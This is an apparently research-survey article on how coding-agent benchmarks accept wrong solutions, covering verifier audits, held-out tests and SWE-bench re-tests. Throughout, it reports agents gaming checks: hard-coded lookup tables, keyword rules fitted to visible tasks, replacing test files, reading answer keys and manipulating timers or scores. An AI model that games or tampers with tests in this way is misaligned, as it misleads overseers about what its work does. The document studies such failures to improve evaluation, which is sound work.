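Researchers found these cases by looking for failures, so they are a poor basis for estimating a rate. The analysis of Sol's attempts is from a set that covers the seven OWE-Bench tasks where visible scores were worst at picking the better attempt, with one model per task. Cole and colleagues say that these analyses show how attempts failed but not how often. The key-value store case was found because a sixfold gain looked suspicious, and a 10% gain might never have prompted anyone to read the code.

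Blatant cases are a minority in the studies that have counted them. Zhao and colleagues classified the programs in their study and found that deliberate exploits were rare, while features that failed to work together were much more common. In Wang and colleagues' study, eleven submissions from the same group of tasks as the database agent scored 90 or more at the end of development but averaged only about 10 on hidden cases. One of the eleven hard-coded its two examples, so most of the shortfall must have other causes.

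The recomputing trick also appeared when Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code without their pipeline on traffic from a photo service. Claude Code built a store that kept only the beginning of each value and recomputed the rest. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this shortcut occurs.

It is harder to establish whether agents intend to exploit a test than how often they do it. Zhao and colleagues call the lookup-table compiler deliberate, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one by accident. But AIDE, which has no understanding of a compiler's purpose, made the final choice between that program and the genuine compiler. Krentsel and colleagues argue that an agent can exploit a flawed test without deceiving anyone or wanting to evade the test. Jitskit's agents were told to maximise speed, and they did so by recomputing the values.

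DeepSeek-V4-Flash also added keyword rules for PinchBench. It recorded in its notes that the version with the highest average had lowered the score on a meeting-summary task from 97 to 0 and on a spreadsheet task from 99 to 5, so it had identified serious losses that the average concealed. The notes don't show that it meant to mislead anyone, and the benchmark's rules selected that version automatically.

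Similar code can also receive different labels. Google's Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded fast paths for functions in the MicroPython practice set, and Cole and colleagues list this among attempts to exploit the task. But they describe Sol's shortcuts on the same task as a failure to test on other programs.

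## Surveys of how agent benchmarks check solutions

Several research teams have surveyed agent benchmarks to learn how many could let a wrong solution pass. None of them specifically counted checks that use only the supplied data. They counted different related faults, such as missing held-out data, thin tests and tasks that an agent can pass without solving, so their percentages aren't comparable with one another.

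### Held-out data for four kinds of claim

If a benchmark's tasks are all public, a developer can build an agent around them, overfitting the benchmark much as an agent can overfit the files in its workspace. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, point out that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks, which typically have only a few hundred tasks. They argue that the more general the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure, the more its held-out data should differ from what developers can see.

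| Level of generality | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with suitable held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One fixed kind of problem, such as school arithmetic | More problems of that kind | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after the website changes | Cases that differ in kind | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Any task in a field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
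| General-purpose | Tasks in several fields | Whole fields | 0 of 3 |

Only eight of the 33 benchmarks had suitable held-out data, even counting those with only a stated plan to add it. Seventeen had none and no announced plan to add any. The first version of *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) covered 17 benchmarks, seven of which had neither held-out data nor an announced plan. The researchers often had to guess which level a benchmark was aiming for, because its developers hadn't made it clear.

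Their example of overfitting is STeP, which at the time led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. STeP scored 35.8%, over ten points more than the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For instance, STeP opens a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a set ending to the site's address, a method that would fail if the site changed its address format. One task may call such procedures dozens of times, so even a small chance of failure per call can matter. If each call had a 2% chance of failing, a task with 30 calls would succeed only 55% of the time.

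Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to score drastically lower on unfamiliar websites, but didn't measure this. They also note that its developers wanted an agent for tasks known in advance, and that the design makes sense for that purpose. But the leaderboard score is misleading as a measure of how well the agent browses the web.

Public cases don't always inflate scores. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) compares three agents on 41 public cases and 41 newly generated ones of the same types. Every agent scored at least as high on the new cases. Codex, for example, averaged 0.973 on the public cases and 0.995 on the new ones. The new cases may have been slightly easier.

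Kapoor and colleagues looked mainly at whether developers could see the tasks, not at which inputs each verifier used, so the count of 17 benchmarks is not a count of those that check solutions only on the supplied data.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues has 43 items, with ten on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Some tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, lack task validity. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible and the agent should refuse, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes.

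Outcome validity, the requirement that a positive result means a completed task, includes six items on test coverage:

- People should check unit tests (tests of single functions or classes) for correctness and quality.
- Developers should also measure the quality of those tests objectively, for example by how much of the code they run.
- Fuzz tests, which compare a submission with a reference program on generated inputs, should include edge cases.
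- The generated inputs should cover the relevant data types, memory layouts and ranges of values.
- Those inputs should also affect the output.
- End-to-end tests, which simulate a user's whole workflow, should exercise all relevant parts of the program.

None of these items covers whether the agent has already seen the test inputs. A separate item requires developers to keep the reference answers away from the agent, but a check that uses only the supplied data can meet that requirement too.

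Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity and all ten on reporting. These totals match the item-by-item scores only if one missed item counts as a failure, so the standard is strict. For example, MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, falls short on task validity only because its prompt omits the version numbers of tools such as Python.

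The item scores are more informative about test coverage. Four of the ten benchmarks run tests on submitted code, and all four missed at least one coverage item. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) and BIRD (database queries) had no objective measure of test quality. KernelBench (GPU kernels) missed all three items on fuzz testing.

The main finding is that such faults can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The only individual result of 100% comes from SWE-Lancer, where an agent could replace the test files and get a perfect score without doing any of the jobs. Zhu and colleagues present this tampering as possible, with no evidence that any ranked agent had done it. The do-nothing agent's 38% score on τ-bench is equally wrong in relative terms, since the agent earned none of it. The errors vary widely in percentage points.

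| Benchmark | Error in the score | Cause | Test coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Up to 100 points too high | An agent can replace the tests | No |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 38 to 40 points too high | An agent can pass by doing nothing or by returning all the data | No |
| KernelBench | 31 points too high | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Yes |
| WebArena | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | Loose matching of answers and an unreliable model as judge | No |
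| OSWorld, browser tasks | 28 points too low | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | No |

Only the KernelBench error comes from poor test coverage. To measure it, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of generated kernels and write tests to expose them. They checked the new tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from an earlier research project. The 31-point error therefore applies to that project's kernels, and a model that wrote more careful code might show a smaller error on the same benchmark.

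The assessment covers benchmarks that major AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. Some benchmark developers have since applied the checklist to their own work. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, reports meeting every relevant item, though a self-assessment is weaker evidence than an outside audit. The benchmark also keeps some tasks private to detect overfitting.

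### Terminal tasks attacked on purpose

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) used agents to search for weak verifiers. They took 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and added an instruction to each prompt telling the agent to get past the verifier without doing the task properly. They ran over 40,000 trials and used a language model to sort them into serious exploits, minor exploits, genuine solutions and trials that earned no reward. In 395 tasks, the agent got around the verifier in at least one trial. The researchers then attacked those tasks more thoroughly, checked some of the results by hand and confirmed 331 as exploitable.

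That is just under 18% of the tasks, which Bercovich's guide for task writers gives as "over 15%". The rate was 13% in the smallest benchmark, 16% in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (14 of 89 tasks) and 24% in Terminal-Bench Pro. One collection, SETA, supplied about three quarters of the tasks and about three quarters of the exploitable ones, so the overall rate mostly reflects SETA.

A minority of these exploits involved tampering. Bercovich and colleagues labelled each of 3,632 successful exploits by method, often with several labels. The most common label, given to 2,243 exploits, was hollow implementation, meaning code that passes the tests but contains no real logic. They labelled 1,071 exploits as fabricating the expected output without computing it. Four labels describe something close to tampering: reading the verifier's source or answer key (529), replacing system software (428), altering shared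 data (322) and manipulating timers or scores (236).

Because the labels overlap, the counts give only a range for each type. Between 62% and 91% of the exploits involved a hollow program or fabricated output, and between 15% and 42% involved tampering. At least 58% therefore passed without tampering, by submitting work that better tests should have rejected. These are shares of successful trials. A few easily exploited tasks may account for many of those trials, so the percentages could differ if counted by task.

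Testing on new inputs would stop only some of the exploits that didn't involve tampering. For example, if a verifier checks only that a file exists, a program that doesn't do the task can pass on any input.

The 18% also depends on the instruction to cheat. Agents may get around the verifier far less often in an ordinary evaluation. Even with that instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the exploitable tasks legitimately in 42% of its trials, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and under 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the count may be too low, because a failed search doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review, so the 16% applies only to the older version.

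### Wrong solutions run through official verifiers

A more direct way to test a verifier is to give it solutions known to be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for six benchmarks, and also submitted correct solutions to find verifiers that were too strict.

They regard the verifiers of DeepSWE, a software benchmark, as the strongest they examined, because its developers wrote them by hand to accept any working implementation. But on 36 of 106 tasks, the verifier gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed, although some of the missing blocks may have mattered little to the task. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 verifiers accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. One of them, for a data-processing task, compares only five totals, so it gives full marks to output that assigns every transaction to an unknown customer.

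Such counts need careful review, as the results for Terminal-Bench 4.0 show. Zhang and colleagues could use only 33 of the 66 tasks they tried, because in the others the reference solution didn't pass in their environment. They made 133 altered solutions by cutting the reference scripts short, deleting lines or corrupting output files. Of these, 44 passed the tests, but a manual review found that 34 of those still met every requirement. The ten wrong ones came from six tasks. The same procedure on Terminal-Bench-Science found five wrong solutions that passed, from three of 39 tasks. The alterations were generic, so alterations aimed at each verifier's weak points would probably have exposed more.

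τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, still has the do-nothing fault. An agent that does nothing receives full marks on 23 of its 146 airline and banking tasks. On another 33, the verifier rejects that agent but accepts at least one near miss, such as a run that skips a required step.

Zhang and colleagues found more verifiers that were too lenient than too strict, but other audits have found many that were too strict. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare each task's instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment. It identified 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. One instruction asked for drugs written as SMILES codes, a text notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script checked for the drugs' names, so an agent that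 followed the instruction would fail.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the audited failures across five benchmarks had been wrongly marked as failures. The figure doesn't show how many wrong solutions passed. A benchmark can make both kinds of error, so counting its faults doesn't show whether its average score is too high or too low.

### From a weakness to a published score

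Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, divide the problem into three steps. The benchmark exposes a shortcut, an agent exploits it, and the resulting score misleads people about the agent's ability. They measure the inflation as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score obtained with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. A survey of verifiers can establish the first step, since one working exploit or one accepted wrong solution proves that a weakness exists. Establishing the second requires records of what agents actually did, and measuring the inflation requires a second score for comparison.

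Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of reward hacking in 67% of the runs on the FrontierScience benchmark. Where they had a comparison score, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These figures come from particular comparisons, so they don't measure the error in a whole benchmark's average.

A survey's count of exploitable tasks can put an upper limit on that error. Suppose a share h of the tasks is exploitable, and an agent gets credit for wrong solutions on a share u of those. Its score is then too high by h × u. *Terminal Wrench* puts h at 15.7% for Terminal-Bench 2.0. An agent that passed every exploitable task with a wrong solution would gain 15.7 percentage points, and one that did so on a tenth of them would gain 1.6. The limit holds only if the researchers found every exploitable task. The value of u for agents told to cheat is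 also a poor guide to u in an ordinary run.

The effect on rankings is also hard to infer from a count of faults. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the checklist study, reports that stronger tests changed the ranking of 24% of the agents on SWE-bench Verified. But *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the benchmark's top ten differ by less than the errors in the tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. Many of the changes in rank may therefore reflect how close the agents' scores were.

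Measuring how much a fault in a verifier changed agents' scores usually requires repairing the verifier and scoring the agents again. Zhu and colleagues did this for CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. For one type of attack, the verifier had counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command never ran. This fault had overstated agents' performance by 32.5 percentage points.

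## Accepted programs tested again with more tests

Software researchers were running further tests on programs that benchmarks had accepted, to see how many failed, years before today's coding agents existed. The oldest studies looked at repair tools that could use the same tests they were later scored on. Most newer studies look at benchmarks with hidden tests, where wrong programs pass because the tests don't check the whole task.

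### Repair tools that searched with the tests

An automated repair tool receives a faulty program and its test suite, in which at least one test fails. GenProg, an early and influential tool, finds the parts of the program that run during the failing tests. It generates patches that delete code there or copy in code from elsewhere in the program, runs the tests on each patch, and builds new patches mainly from those that pass the most tests. It stops when it finds a patch that passes every test, which researchers call a plausible patch. Early evaluations counted plausible patches as fixes, which made these evaluations visible-only checks.

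GenProg was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined its patches and found a correct one for only two defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch produced the right output even on the original tests. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program had finished without an error code, so they accepted any output. The other 18 defects each had a patch that produced the right output on all the original tests, but for 16 of them every patch was wrong. These 16 are better evidence of how wrong patches can pass when a test suite covers too little, since the 37 also depended on broken scripts.

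Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting functionality. If a feature crashes the program, removing the feature stops the crash, and the patch passes as long as no test uses that feature. Some plausible patches also introduced security holes.

To see how much GenProg's search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, compared with GenProg's 18 and two. They also repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched wrongly, but it produced no patches. The better tests had removed the false successes, but GenProg could rarely build a correct patch to replace them. Another project had found a way to generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could construct only three of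 those patches.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each of the six programs had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and software generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. The repair tools used the instructor's tests, and the researchers scored the patches on the second suite.

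For 60% of the programs it tried, GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given. Its median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, as did the median patch from TrpAutoRepair, a simpler tool that tries single edits at random. The held-out percentages are coarse because each program had only six to ten held-out tests, so a single failure lowered a patch's score by at least 10 percentage points.

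When Smith and colleagues gave the tools only a quarter or a half of the instructor's tests, the patches did worse on the held-out suite. Patches built on the generated tests and scored on the instructor's tests also did much worse than patches built on the instructor's tests and scored on the generated ones. If a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

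The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. While working, the students could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves.

Later studies of repair tools also found that most plausible patches were wrong. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a measurement that 73% to 81% of plausible patches were wrong on two sets of C programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,988 plausible patches from a tool called PraPR, of which only 83 were labelled correct. These rates are little evidence about current agents, because an agent can read the description of the problem, whereas GenProg edits code without any information about what the program is for.

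Wu and colleagues also tested language models in a setup similar to GenProg's. On each of 449 software tasks, a model wrote a patch that had to pass automatically generated tests to be accepted. When the researchers ran the accepted patches on tests they had withheld, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (50 of 229) and 33% of GPT-4o's (58 of 176) failed.

The models then revised their patches using the generated tests. Each model gained 22 accepted patches, but the number that also passed the withheld tests rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o, so an accepted patch was less likely to be correct than before the revision.

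A natural response is to give the tool more tests. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) did this for Nopol, another repair tool, and distinguished patches that break something else from patches that only partly fix the problem. According to Wu and colleagues, the added tests reduced new breakage in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Partial fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two. Tests generated from a faulty program record its current behaviour, so they can help prevent a patch from breaking what already works, but they can't specify what is missing.

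### Hidden tests that left part of the task unchecked

HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, normally keeps its tests out of the model's instructions. In 2023 the EvalPlus project enlarged those tests about 80-fold to create HumanEval+. A model wrote new inputs and a program altered them, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. Written conditions filtered out inputs that the exercise didn't allow, and a reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Stroebl and colleagues later used HumanEval+ to find wrong programs that the original tests had accepted.

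That method suits a function that takes a list and returns a number. It is harder to apply to SWE-bench, where an agent receives a whole code repository and a problem report, called an issue. The verifier runs tests taken from the developers' fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual check of 251 patches from one agent that found 12.75% were wrong but had passed.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such patches. They had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' accepted patches, and reviewed the differences by hand. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test had gaps in both the x and y values. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths, so it failed when only x had a gap.

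UTBoost found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across two overlapping subsets of SWE-bench. On 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 92 of 584 accepted patches. On 23 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, they rejected 170 of 599. The study's total of 345 wrongly accepted patches also includes some that passed because SWE-bench's parser misread test results in the logs. Correcting the parser exposed 79 wrong passes on Verified, nearly as many as the new tests did.

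The corrections changed the rank of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite and 24% of those on Verified. The leader on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with the agent that had been second.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that SWE-bench also leaves out existing tests, because its verifier runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. They ran every test file in each repository on 877 accepted patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

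They then had a language model try to write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix gave different results. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests. One patch was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In a certain mode, creating a point with real coordinates caused an error saying that they were imaginary. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode, which removed the error but also allowed imaginary coordinates.

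A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. Counting only the definite errors, they estimated that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the estimate would be about 31%. Much of that uncertainty comes from issues that don't specify precisely what the program should do.

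*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate. It first added tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It then used a language model to write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

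All 30 agents changed rank, though the original top five had been within 2.4 points of one another.

| Check on accepted SWE-bench Verified patches | Patches examined | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| All the developers' test files | 877 | 7.8% |
| Generated comparisons and manual review | 877 | 11% (estimate) |
| UTBoost's added tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS's added tests | 11,041 | 19.8% |

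The last two rows cover the same patches, yet one set of tests rejected about 20 times as many as the other. A low rejection rate may therefore mean only that the tests were not thorough. A high rate may include some correct patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks had required details specific to the developers' fix. They revised those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the figure to 15%.

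Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One issue was a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The original test used only text passwords. The new test used other types of value, such as numbers, and rejected 25 patches that didn't convert them to text. The developers' fix does convert them, but the request as summarised in the study doesn't mention numbers.

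### Re-tests and audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. SWE-bench Pro's tests had similar weaknesses. When SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, the scores of 13 agents on those tasks fell by an average of 16 points. The drop across the whole benchmark would probably be smaller, because the sample left out tasks that no agent had passed, and those have no false positives to remove.

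*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong written the day after OpenAI's announcement, describes an audit of 100 random tasks. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. One task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests supplied an email address, so neither checked the new feature.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Many of the broken tasks rejected correct work rather than accepting incorrect work. OpenAI's reviewers, working with AI agents, found tests with low coverage in 4.1% of the tasks, while a separate group of human engineers found them in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low, because the first stage of the audit relied partly on records of failed attempts, and lenient tests tend to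 produce passes.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and found 34 with insufficient tests. One task was to add a cache, which stores results for later use. The tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass. The team discarded 33 of these tasks instead of writing new tests, and added one check to the other.

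Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so it passes nearly all the tests, but adversarial testing might still reject some of its patches. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS found at least one wrongly accepted patch in half of the tasks, even though 93 developers had helped to screen that benchmark.

### Why visibility and coverage need different remedies

GenProg's deletions and the SymPy patch both counted as successes in the benchmark score and both failed further tests, but they had passed for different reasons. GenProg discarded patches until one satisfied the tests, so the tests shaped the result. The agent that patched SymPy never saw the issue's hidden test, and its patch passed because that test didn't include imaginary coordinates.

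The distinction between visible and hidden tests is less clear in practice. SWE-bench's verifier also reruns some tests that were already in the repository, where the agent can run them too. Wu and colleagues count a hidden test as visible to the search if its result helps choose the patch.

An evaluator can separate the two faults by running a finished program on two more sets of tests. The first is a random part of the original suite, withheld from the start. A program that passes the visible tests but does badly on this set has been fitted to the visible tests. The second set tests requirements the original suite missed. If a program does well on the first set but badly on the second, the original suite has a gap in coverage. Smith and colleagues' held-out suite came from a different source than the visible one, so their results combine both effects.

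A test with imaginary coordinates caught the SymPy patch, which hiding SWE-bench's tests more carefully would not have done. Such tests are hard to write, because a test that confirms the developers' fix may still accept wrong patches. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured this on 619 tasks with 82,579 patches collected from agents. The best set of generated tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of tasks. It did both and also sorted every sampled patch correctly in only 9% of tasks, with correctness decided by the benchmarks' own tests.

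When a repair tool or an agent can see the tests, adding more closes particular gaps but also gives it more to fit. The compiler that looked up its answers would have needed only a longer table. To catch this, the evaluator has to score the finished program on tests that were not used to build it.

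## Visible and hidden tests compared on software tasks

SpecBench, AgentSWE and EvilGenie each score the same finished software twice, once on tests the agent could use while working and once on tests it never saw. The gap between the two scores ranges from less than one percentage point to 100, and much of that variation comes from how the hidden tests relate to the visible ones.

| Benchmark | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Visible–hidden gap |
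|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBench | Single features | Combinations of those features | Up to 100 points |
| AgentSWE, building an agent | 2 cases | 6 cases that cover more of the requirement | 39 points on average in one set of ten runs |
| AgentSWE, improving an agent | 10 to 50 cases | 25 to 100 cases from the same pool | 11 points on average, measured on the improvement |
| EvilGenie | Most of a puzzle's tests | A random sample of the same puzzle's tests | 1 to 4 points |

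### SpecBench: larger programs, larger gaps

Each of SpecBench's 30 tasks requires writing a complete program, such as a web server or a spreadsheet engine. Zhao and colleagues measure the size of a task by the length of a reference program that passes every test, visible and hidden. The shortest is a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines, and the longest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

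A coding agent writes and edits the software, and an outer search program decides which version the agent should work on next. The coding agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source tool, with models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Over about 2,000 runs, nearly every combination scored close to perfect on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished one agent from another.

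The gap between visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. That level rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, or about 50 points from the parser to the kernel. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

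The abstract gives the increase as 28 points and omits that it describes the worst runs. Program length also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have parts that interact in subtle ways, while some long ones divide into separate parts. The many runs covered only 30 tasks, eight of them over 25,000 lines.

Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, tended to have smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, but even the strongest models had a gap. Because visible scores hardly differed between models, a team that switched to a cheaper model could get much worse software without noticing any change in its test results.

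Zhao and colleagues compared three search strategies. Linear revises one version repeatedly and submits the last version. Autoresearch also revises one version at a time, but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE, the program that chose the memorising compiler, explores several branches.

None of the three methods, AIDE, Autoresearch and Linear, was best for every agent. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex got its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Linear submits the final version whatever its score, so choosing the version with the highest visible score can't have caused Claude Code's gap under Linear. The problem must have arisen while the agent was writing the program.

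Longer searches didn't reliably help either. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and for Codex and Claude Code it increased late in the search. The worst gaps often grew too. An earlier study by the same team found a stronger effect on 43 GPU programming tasks. The agent could measure the speed of its code in isolation, while the hidden test measured the speed of training a whole model with that code. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26 percentage points after ten steps and by 58 after 100 steps.

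### AgentSWE: two examples and six hidden cases

In AgentSWE, coding agents build or modify other agents. Wang and colleagues set ten Creation tasks, which start from an empty folder, and ten Editing tasks, which add features to an existing product such as the coding assistant Aider. In five Optimization tasks, the coding agent tries to raise a working agent's score on an established benchmark.

The quantity they want to measure is the fidelity of the delivered agent, â, to a written requirement, q:

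F(â; q) = V(â) · E_x E_y [μ_q(x, y)]

Here x is a case that the requirement covers, y is what the agent does on that case, and μ is how well y satisfies the requirement, from 0 to 1. The two E's average over cases and over repeated runs, since an agent may behave differently each time. V is 1 if the agent meets basic conditions, such as starting up and producing readable output, and 0 if it doesn't. In the actual scoring, an execution that fails these conditions gets zero for its case.

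A requirement covers far more cases than anyone could run, so the benchmark estimates F once on the provided cases and once on the hidden ones.

The hidden Creation and Editing cases are deliberately broader than the provided ones. In a task to build a translator for scientific PDFs, one provided case requires a Chinese translation of a document with a scanned page. One hidden case requires a Japanese translation of a two-column paper in which a paragraph continues onto the next page.

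The 50 Creation runs in the main comparison averaged 11 out of 100 on the hidden cases, and 20 of them scored zero. The 11 runs with visible scores of 90 or more averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, so a high visible score did not indicate a better agent.

Those eleven runs exaggerate the typical gap, because Wang and colleagues picked them for their high visible scores. Another set of runs gives a fairer estimate. In these, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built all ten Creation agents, and each agent had 25 minutes per case. The last visible scores averaged 70 and the hidden scores 32, and the visible score was higher on every task. The same model also ran inside the finished agents and judged their work, and it built each agent only once, so the figures could be quite different with other models.

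The Optimization tasks test overfitting more cleanly because the provided and hidden cases come from the same pool and use the original benchmarks' scoring. The selected versions beat the starting agent by an average of 13.1 points on the provided cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In nine of the 25 runs, the score rose on the provided cases and fell on the hidden ones.

The keyword rules for PinchBench produced some of the clearest reversals between provided and hidden tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rules gained 8 points on the provided tasks but lost 15 on the hidden ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rules also lost 15 points on the hidden tasks.

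Other improvements carried over to the hidden tests. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first version of the agent scored zero on the 50 provided questions because it left out an authorization code. The next version restored the code and changed the research instructions. It scored 34 on the provided questions and 46 on the hidden ones, where the starting agent had scored 18.

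Luck could account for much of the difference between 13.1 and 1.8. The benchmark selected whichever of up to five versions had the best visible score, and the scores of agents built on language models vary from run to run. When Wang and colleagues retested unchanged starting agents on the same hidden cases, the scores had standard deviations of 4.5 to 20.8 points, depending on the benchmark. If the scores of five equally good versions vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will average about 12 points above their true level. In 19 of the 25 runs, the chosen version led the next best by at most one solved case.

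Choosing a version that scored well by luck inflates the visible score, but reading the code can't reveal it. Wang and colleagues also read the code and records of each run, and found that 14 of the 25 Optimization runs had fitted the agent to the visible cases. In four of those runs, this fitting was the main cause of failure. These four runs account for 56 of the 125 hidden cases on which a new version did worse than the starting agent.

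### EvilGenie: three ways to detect cheating

EvilGenie gives agents ten minutes for each of 154 hard programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Gabor and colleagues compared three agents, Codex (GPT-5), Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). These are 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the comparison of detection methods is still useful.

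The gaps between visible and hidden test results were small. On the 145 puzzles with sound tests, 48% of Claude Code's programs passed every visible test and 44% passed the hidden tests too. The figures for Codex were 79% and 77%, and Gemini CLI's differed by less than one percentage point. Hard-coding was rare, appearing in three of Claude Code's programs, one of Codex's and none of Gemini CLI's.

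Nine programs across the three agents passed all the visible tests for these puzzles but failed a hidden one. After human review, Gabor and colleagues classified two of the nine as reward hacking, three as heuristic solutions and four as legitimate attempts. Of the legitimate attempts, three were too slow and one missed an edge case. Treating every such failure as reward hacking would have misclassified seven of the nine programs.

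Hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every hidden test because those tests didn't include the inputs on which the solutions fail. Most of its hard-coded programs covered only a few cases and failed even the visible tests, so they didn't show the suspicious pattern of passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones.

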